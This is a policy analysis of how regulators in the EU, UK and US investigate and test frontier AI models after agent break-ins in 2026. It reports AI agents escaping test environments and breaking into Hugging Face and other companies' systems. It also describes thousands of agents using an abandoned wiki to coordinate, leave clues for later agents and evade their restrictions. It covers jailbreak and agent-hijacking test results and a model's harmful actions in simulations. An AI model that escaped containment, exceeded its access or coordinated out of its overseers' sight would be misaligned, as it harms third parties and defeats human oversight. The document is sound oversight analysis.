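On 14 October, Euronews reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Constantin relays that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. House Democrats had also found the replies they received insufficient six weeks earlier, but could only send another letter.

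The Office asked more questions on Friday 6 November, which Virkkunen described to journalists in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. The companies must report serious incidents to the Office and had done so, she said, but the reports did not give an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that other developers had also had incidents, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

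Her last point implies that an RFI can't recover information a company never recorded. A company can be fined for negligently giving an incomplete answer, so it has a reason to search its logs properly, but that doesn't help if it never logged what an agent did. The Office would then have to ask whether the poor monitoring was itself a breach. Its August questions about monitoring covered only models already on the market.

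Accounts also differ on when the Office first asked specifically about the break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates this to October, citing people familiar with the matter. Virkkunen described the earlier requests as general and November's as specific. The French site KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* counts two requests to each company. This fits her version slightly better, because separate requests in August, October and November would make three.

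KultureGeek reports that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, 18 days after the last questions. The Commission has not published them, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether OpenAI gave the Office the yearly incident count that it had not given Congress. The procedural rules protect business secrets in documents the Commission obtains for formal proceedings. Casar, by contrast, put both companies' replies on his website. The public may therefore learn less from compulsory answers than from voluntary ones, even if the regulator learns much more.

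On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December, the Commission had not opened proceedings. Doing so would signal that it was considering a fine, but would add little to the Office's ability to gather evidence, because the Office can already send requests for information and demand access to models.

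### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

Because the break-ins happened during tests, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers them, Constantin reports.

SpringLex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market. Read literally, these provisions mean that a model not yet on the market is not legally a general-purpose AI model, so its developer would have no duty under the Act to assess its risks.

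The opposing argument starts from Article 55, which lists the duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. If the Act did not cover models before release, the word "development" would have little purpose. According to the European Commission's account of the rules, providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. That duty would be odd if the Act did not apply until launch. The Commission's 2025 guidelines go further and treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run.

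People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then allege that the company had poor safeguards for its tests, which is easier to fit under Article 55 than a general claim to regulate research.

On the narrow reading, no duty under the Act ever applied to OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, however badly a test of it might have gone. On the lifecycle reading, OpenAI had to manage the model's risks from the start of training. On a possible middle reading, the duties apply once a company releases a model but then also cover how the company developed it. This would give "development" some meaning but leave out every model a company never releases.

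Each side can point to bad consequences of the other's reading of the Act. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a developer has to let it try one in a closed environment. If every failed test could lead to a fine, companies might run fewer tests or say less when something went wrong. But the narrow reading would leave internal deployment before release outside the Act, and Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether or not the model responsible was on sale.

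The text gives the Commission a reasonable but uncertain case. Its strongest argument may be factual, because the exemption covers activity before a model goes on the market and gives a company little help if the agent ran on a model that Europeans could already use. The Office's question about which models were involved is therefore especially important. Because developers update their models often, the parties could also disagree about whether a tested version was a new model or a small change to one already on sale.

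The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Office could argue that a test fell under that phrase once it reached Hugging Face's live systems. This argument is weaker, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and neither company says it planned to attack anybody.

The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct that predates its power to impose fines. The duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's first three cases all came before the Office gained its powers. That defence would not cover weaknesses that continued after 2 August or a misleading answer to the questions of 6 November.

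Only the Court of Justice can settle these points, and it will not do so until a company challenges a Commission decision. In the meantime, both companies have answered the RFIs. Refusing would have exposed them to fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, with only an untested reading of the law as a defence.

### Enough staff for the job?

Reading technical replies from more than 30 companies is slow, and few people have the skills to evaluate a frontier model. In October, Virkkunen said that advanced models were becoming harder to assess, and that assessing them well required a high level of expertise and enough time.

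Christoph judged in May that the Office had far too few resources for its task. He said the unit that oversees models with systemic risk was small and the supply of independent evaluators who could help it was even smaller. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The present shortfall is hard to calculate because neither the unit's current headcount nor its budget appears to be public.

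The European Parliament and Council acknowledged the problem in the Omnibus, which says the Office must receive "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget process, but gives no figure. The accompanying text calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. The same law added to the Office's work by making it responsible for products that companies build on their own models and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can recover its costs from a company in cases of non-compliance involving those products, but only after it has hired the investigators.

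The AI Office has outside help from the Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts can warn it about systemic risks and ask it to send a request for information. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the Office's lead scientific adviser. The Office can also hire experts from a standing list to carry out evaluations. It must consider whether they have had contracts with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on independence, but it may count against some of the most experienced evaluators, because developers hire them too.

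The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is the best guide to what happens next. Its rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they persuaded platforms to take the law seriously. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening its case.

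If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved about as quickly as it did against X. Christoph notes that the platform team had more staff and years of experience enforcing competition law, so matching its pace would be an achievement for the AI Office. Bloomberg expects the cases to add to tensions with the United States, which may lead the Commission to move more cautiously this time.

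OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 Cyber to GPT-6.1 Astra between May and September 2026, so a fine in late 2028 would punish it for how it tested models it had probably long since retired. Binding commitments could take effect much sooner. If OpenAI offered to isolate its test environments from the internet and let outsiders check them, the Commission could make that promise enforceable without first winning the argument over unreleased models.

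## Government testing of models by agreement

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. Even so, both have had far more access than any legislative committee, including to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards.

### How a test works

A test starts with an agreement on what the testers may use and what they must keep secret. Governments generally keep the detailed agreements confidential. The company then gives the institute access, which can vary widely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that everyone use the same three terms for this access. With black-box access, testers type requests and read the replies, as a customer would. With white-box access, they can examine the model's internal workings, including its weights.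 Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the company's internal documents.

To measure a dangerous skill, testers often want a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. An ordinary model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may lack the skill, or it may only have been trained to refuse. A helpful-only model that tries and fails is more likely to lack the skill. To measure safeguards, testers need the version that has them, so that they can try to get past them.

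OpenAI described this kind of access in a September 2025 account of its work with both institutes. Since May, AISI had been attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in the company's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and internal details of how they worked. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Because the testers knew much that an outside attacker would have had to guess, they could find in weeks what might otherwise have come out only after release.

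Testing before a launch is often rushed. When the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release in December 2024, they cautioned that they had limited time and resources. Testers can nearly always use another week, but the company loses sales with every week of delay. A short test may miss a dangerous ability because nobody had time to look for it.

The company sees AISI's test results and can fix problems before launch, but it alone decides whether to release the model. AISI also briefs ministers and publishes some of its findings, and developers often summarise its work in their system cards. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, reports that AISI's more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, work under strict non-disclosure agreements. A select committee therefore can't expect an AISI tester to speak freely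 about a particular model.

### What the tests have found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. Some people suspected a publicity exercise. According to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun called the reaction "drama". AISI had early access to the model, so it could check Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking ability.

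AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into small computer systems to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

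The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. Still, the tests did much to settle the argument about publicity. The UK government reported the results in its *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* the week after the announcement, sooner than a committee could easily have arranged a hearing. It said AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before, and now thought frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously.

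AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined results from about two years of tests. Models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from around a tenth in early 2024. In every system it tested, AISI had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. But these were becoming harder to find. Expert testers needed about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

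Computer Weekly quotes Narayan welcoming the report as "evidence, not speculation". The report was good evidence about the technology, but much less useful for scrutinising a particular company, because AISI did not say which developer's safeguards failed in 10 minutes.

CAISI's most detailed published results are on Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow the hidden instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

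CAISI did not need permission to test DeepSeek's models, since anyone can download their weights. Its findings on American models tend to reach the public through the developers. OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. An attacker who combined them with agent hijacking could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Cooperation succeeded in this case, but companies have more reason to publicise flaws they fixed quickly than flaws they chose not to fix.

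### What AISI cannot do

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October 2026 that the institute does not certify models, or approve or reject them, according to Infobae. He acknowledged that it cannot stop a company from releasing a model that AISI considers dangerous. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, told the same hearing that the whole regime is voluntary for now.

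These answers affect how much a company's statement that AISI has tested its model should reassure people. AISI sets no pass mark, so the statement is true whether the testers found nothing or found a serious problem that the company chose not to fix.

In June, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before launch, some of which could help people extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the launch anyway. AISI has found jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so the seriousness of the finding depends on how much effort the jailbreaks took and whether Anthropic had fixed them by launch. The peer did not say. If AISI had told Anthropic to wait, Anthropic could have ignored it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later warned that voluntary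 cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ.

Official figures on AISI's work are not very informative either. In April 2026, ministers said AISI had tested over 30 models, the same figure Narayan had given Parliament six months earlier. Neither answer included the number of tests done before release, or the number of models AISI had requested but not received.

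### The memoranda with developers

The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. The agreements cover much more than safety. Anthropic's includes the use of its Claude models in public services, and OpenAI's includes public services and investment in computing infrastructure. Google DeepMind agreed to give British scientists priority access to some of its research tools. All three companies also agreed to work with AISI. OpenAI was to share technical information on capabilities and security risks, while Google DeepMind offered access to its models and data for joint safety research.

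Both sides mostly promise to explore, share and collaborate. OpenAI's memorandum states that it is voluntary and not legally binding, so the government could not go to court if the company stopped sharing information.

In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with the three companies. Narayan pointed to an assistant Anthropic was developing for the government's website and to OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice. On safety, he said OpenAI and Anthropic had each addressed dozens of vulnerabilities that AISI helped identify before they released their models. He named no target or deadline for access to future models.

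The memoranda also put ministers in an awkward position. The government wants these companies' investment, uses their products and relies on their goodwill to test their models. A minister who publicly criticised a developer for refusing AISI access could put all three at risk.

### From a legal order to a moral pledge in the United States

For a little over a year, the United States required some developers to report on their models, though it did not require them to give officials access. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on national security supplies, to make companies training the most powerful models report their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their own safety tests. The threshold was initially 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. President Trump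 revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept the arrangement. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards.

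That is a respectable number for an institute with such a small budget. But CAISI cannot make a company renew its agreement, and the agreements do not require CAISI to publish its findings.

In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The White House had not released the document by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Congress and the public therefore could not compare a company's conduct with the framework's terms.

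The White House did publish its next agreement. On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed a two-page accord, which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

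The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. The company should also make sure that its models don't break into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
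3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that problems are fixed.

Much of the accord is sensible. The first layer covers models in training, which many rules leave out, and a board committee would at least give directors a duty to read about problems. But the accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. None of the four layers gives CAISI a role, and reports go to the company's own board.

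Trump called the accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at a hearing the next day that a company could choose to stop being "morally bound", as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Legislators who want such a law can point out that the companies have already accepted the measures in principle.

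### How AISI lost access in September 2026

Doubts about voluntary access arose soon after AISI was founded. Developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to submit new models for testing. Six months later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raised concern at suggestions that some had not done so. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that refused and publish the company's justification. Ministers have not adopted that policy, and in January 2026 Narayan declined to say which companies had given early access.

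The American government also began to affect what AISI could test in the summer of 2026. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Byrne saying on 8 July that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan did not dispute this and described at length how Britain could gain leverage, starting with a supply of Nvidia chips.

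Sandle's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation* reports him saying on 3 August that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from a Western company, and that no country except the United States could match this. Four weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, the model it had decided not to submit to AISI.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier.

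| Model | AISI's access before release | Explanation or official comment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Early access to check its cyber abilities |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by June 2026 | Yes | Mythos 5 was otherwise limited to selected US organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | AISI's director cited it as proof of continuing access |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | No | Anthropic said no organisation outside the US had access |
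| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September 2026 | Reportedly withheld | White House wanted US tests first |
| Gemini 4 Argon, tests under way by 12 October 2026 | Not stated | A minister confirmed that AISI was testing it |

Anthropic has not fully explained why it kept Mythos 5.1 from UK pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the company also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations but let AISI test it. One possible reason for the change is an earlier incident involving AISI's tests of Claude, after which Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment. In that incident, a human rejected code from the model, and investigators found no real-world harm. Neither Anthropic nor AISI has publicly given this as the reason.

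The White House's explanation is also incomplete. A senior official told Politico that holding models back had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But only weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That fits the policy only if American testers had already finished with the model.

The request had a reasonable purpose. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. If a model can find unknown flaws in federal computers, it makes sense to fix those flaws before more people use the model. A delay of a few days would do Britain little harm if the launch also waited. If the launch goes ahead, AISI can still test the public version, but too late to get problems fixed before release.

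In Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulation runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The company cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. Without access, Britain's AISI lost the chance to try to reproduce the improvement and to check whether it held up in a different kind of test.

In a letter to Byrne in September, De Zoete defended AISI's position, writing that its "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan did not say which of their models AISI had received. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he is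 confident about access but adds that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The official position had changed little by December. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore says in a written answer dated 3 December that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). This could be true even if AISI had not tested several of them.

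### Would a legal right of access work better?

Supporters of the voluntary system argue that companies tell a partner more than they would tell an inspector. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that making AISI a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. OpenAI's engineers may well have been more willing to explain how their safeguards worked because AISI could not fine them for the weaknesses it found. Informal cooperation can also start quickly, and AISI had tested Mythos while the European Commission was still holding meetings about it.

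That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Commission could not yet compel Anthropic to give it access either. AISI probably benefited from its experienced staff and its record of useful tests, and it would keep both if Parliament gave it legal powers.

One argument for a legal right of access is that companies now decide what to submit, and it has been clear since September that a foreign government can influence their decision. *Safety first?*, a 2024 article by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had already called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. A legal right would also protect cooperative developers, because rivals could no longer get to market sooner by skipping the tests.

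After taking office that July, Labour took a partial step by promising to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Labour has not kept the promise. Even if it had, AISI might not have gained the power to demand a model, because the stated aim was to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role".

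According to the Society for Computers & Law, the separate regulator that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed would be able to require independent verification of a developer's safety claims. Keeping the regulator separate would address much of the worry about trust, because AISI's staff would not impose penalties. Companies might still become more guarded if AISI passed everything it learned to the regulator. Parliament could limit this by protecting routine reports of weaknesses that a company promptly fixes, while requiring AISI to report serious dangers to the regulator.

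Jurisdiction is the harder problem. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, just as the EU's rules apply to models on its market. But such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to American organisations. If the American government told a company to withhold a model from AISI and the British government ordered the company to hand it over, the company might delay its British launch. British customers would then wait longer, and AISI would still not have the model.

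A legal right would therefore help most with the majority of models, which companies want to sell in Britain. For the rest, ministers would still have to negotiate with the US government. In the meantime, ministers could make the voluntary system more transparent by publishing, after each major release, whether AISI had access beforehand, for how long and to which version. This would not reveal trade secrets once the model was on sale, and AISI has already disclosed some of this information for GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1.

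## Compulsory safety disclosures and incident reports

Disclosure laws require companies to publish certain documents and report certain events without being asked, whereas an official who sends a letter or a request for information has to know roughly what to ask about. California has had such a law for frontier developers since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's disclosure duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

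### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Californian law, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

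A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. These summaries can go in an ordinary system card, so companies that already published thorough ones had little to add. But a company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, now risks a penalty. Because companies still write the frameworks themselves, they can make commitments so vague that they are hard to break.

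The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, and probably has less experience with model evaluations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, shares the main definitions in California's law, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere, and New York has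 already followed much of the law's wording.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it cannot gain time by delaying its own conclusion. This wording would make it easier to fault a company that, like OpenAI in May 2026, saw warning signs but did not understand their implications.

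New York's RAISE Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers will pay its costs. From January, a large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and contact people before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The office can also write rules, for example to require more information after an incident. SB 53 does not give California's office a general power to make rules.

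### The EU's deadlines

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for these reports for companies that sign it. A signatory must report within two days if its model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days if there is a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline is ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

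The first EU report must describe the chain of events, the victims, the model involved and the company's response. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report with a root-cause analysis is due within 60 days of the resolution. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use, so an EU report should give an investigator much more information.

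Signatories also have to give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, along with a report on each model. The public gets only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. As written, these rules give the European regulator more information than American regulators receive, though the European public may get less than the American public does.

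| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations, with a link to New York | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What the company publishes | Framework; report with each new model | Framework; report with each new model | Summaries, where necessary |
| What it files regularly | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The same summaries; ownership and contact details | Full framework; model reports |
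| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
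| Confidentiality of incident reports | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual totals from January 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual totals from January 2028 | Confidential, with no duty to publish |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

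A company with revenue of just over $500 million, the smallest that California counts as large, would face a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation there and €15 million in the EU. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million. Both state laws apply these penalties only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but not face them.

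### A break-in during a test

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that agents it was testing have escaped their closed environment and entered another company's live systems. The agents copied some passwords. Nobody was hurt, and repairing the damage will cost $5 million. The developer has not yet released the model behind the agents.

In California, the developer would have nothing to report if 10^26 or fewer computing operations went into the model. Above that threshold, the event must still fit one of four definitions of a "critical safety incident". Two of them require a death or bodily injury. Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A $5 million break-in falls far below that damage threshold.

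The last definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the agents hid what they were doing, the developer might have to report the incident. It could reply that the deception was part of a security test, although a test of hacking ability isn't obviously a test of whether a model will deceive its own developer. If the agents broke in without hiding anything, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the incident.

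New York uses the same four definitions, so the answer would be the same there, provided the developer built, deployed or ran the model at least partly in the state. The office must consider passing incident reports to the state's attorney general, who can sue. This could help enforcement, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to interpret the definitions narrowly.

The EU's Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so a signatory ought to report this one within five days. But the AI Act has its own definition of a serious incident, which overrides the Code and does not mention cyberattacks. It covers serious harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The developer could argue that some stolen passwords and a $5 million bill are not serious enough. The AI Office could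 answer that the passwords exposed personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right. The developer could also argue that the Act does not apply to unreleased models.

Official guidance is of little help here. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, not general-purpose models. A cautious company would probably file a report, which the Code does not treat as an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares this approach with how EU law treats data breach notices, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

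| | California | New York | EU, for a signatory of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the break-in reportable? | Only if the model is above the threshold and its deception showed greater catastrophic risk | The same, with a link to New York | Probably, if the Act covers the unreleased model |
| To whom? | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
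| By when? | 16 March | 4 March | 6 March |
| Would the public learn of it? | Only as part of anonymised totals, in January 2028 | Only as part of anonymised totals, in January 2028 | Not through any duty to publish |

Legislators are slightly more likely than the public to find out about an incident. California's attorney general or its emergency office may send a report to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government, and New York's office may share one with other public bodies. Both states must also let members of the public report incidents, a channel Hugging Face could have used. The offices must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

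If the agents had reached the other company's login page but failed to get in, none of the three laws would normally require a report. Signatories to the Code must consider near misses in their own risk assessments, but the AI Office receives data on them mainly in reports on serious incidents. Aviation investigators, by contrast, learn a great deal from near-collisions.

### What companies have reported

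The European Commission has confirmed that it received an incident report from OpenAI about DseWiki, the abandoned German developers' site that Senator Blumenthal asked about in September. Four security researchers found that thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used the site between 11 May and 2 July 2026 to store results, pass each other links and answers, and leave clues for later agents. Some tried to get round their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. ABC Color reports that the researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, which is lower than the total in Blumenthal's letter.

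Most of this was milder than breaking into Hugging Face, so OpenAI either interprets "serious incident" fairly broadly or thought it safer to file. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, declined to say when the report had arrived. The date would show whether OpenAI told the regulator before or after outsiders exposed the activity. The Code requires signatories to check research papers and media reports for signs of incidents involving their models, so a company can't rely only on its own monitoring.

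These duties have not kept the Commission fully informed. Henna Virkkunen admitted in November that it had learned of some incidents from the press. A reporting deadline cannot help when nobody at the company has noticed the incident. A company could also notice an incident but decide that it was not serious enough to report, which is a weakness in the definition. ECO also quotes Virkkunen as saying that agents had escaped into other companies' services and caused damage. This suggests the Commission would not readily accept that a break-in like the one on 1 March was too minor to report.

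No incident report to California's emergency office appears to have become public. The law keeps these reports confidential, so their absence from the public record does not indicate how many the office has received. The first official figures are due from January 2027. If they are close to zero for a year that included the summer's break-ins, the most likely explanation will be that the law is narrow.

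Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the bill Newsom had vetoed, called that a mistake.

### Powerful models below the threshold

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used far less computing than that threshold.

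This leaves a large gap in both state laws. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, but its release reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports need only cover models above it. On the forum LessWrong, the commenter backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having exceeded 10^26. If they did, Anthropic is still covered as a company, but most of the models it released in 2026 are not. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require them to.

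Legislators cannot fix this by counting more stages of training, because Anthropic's figure and the definition in SB 53 already include reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after it has learned from text. Neither state's definition mentions the computing used to train a larger model whose output helps to train a smaller one, so some of the computing behind a small model may not count.

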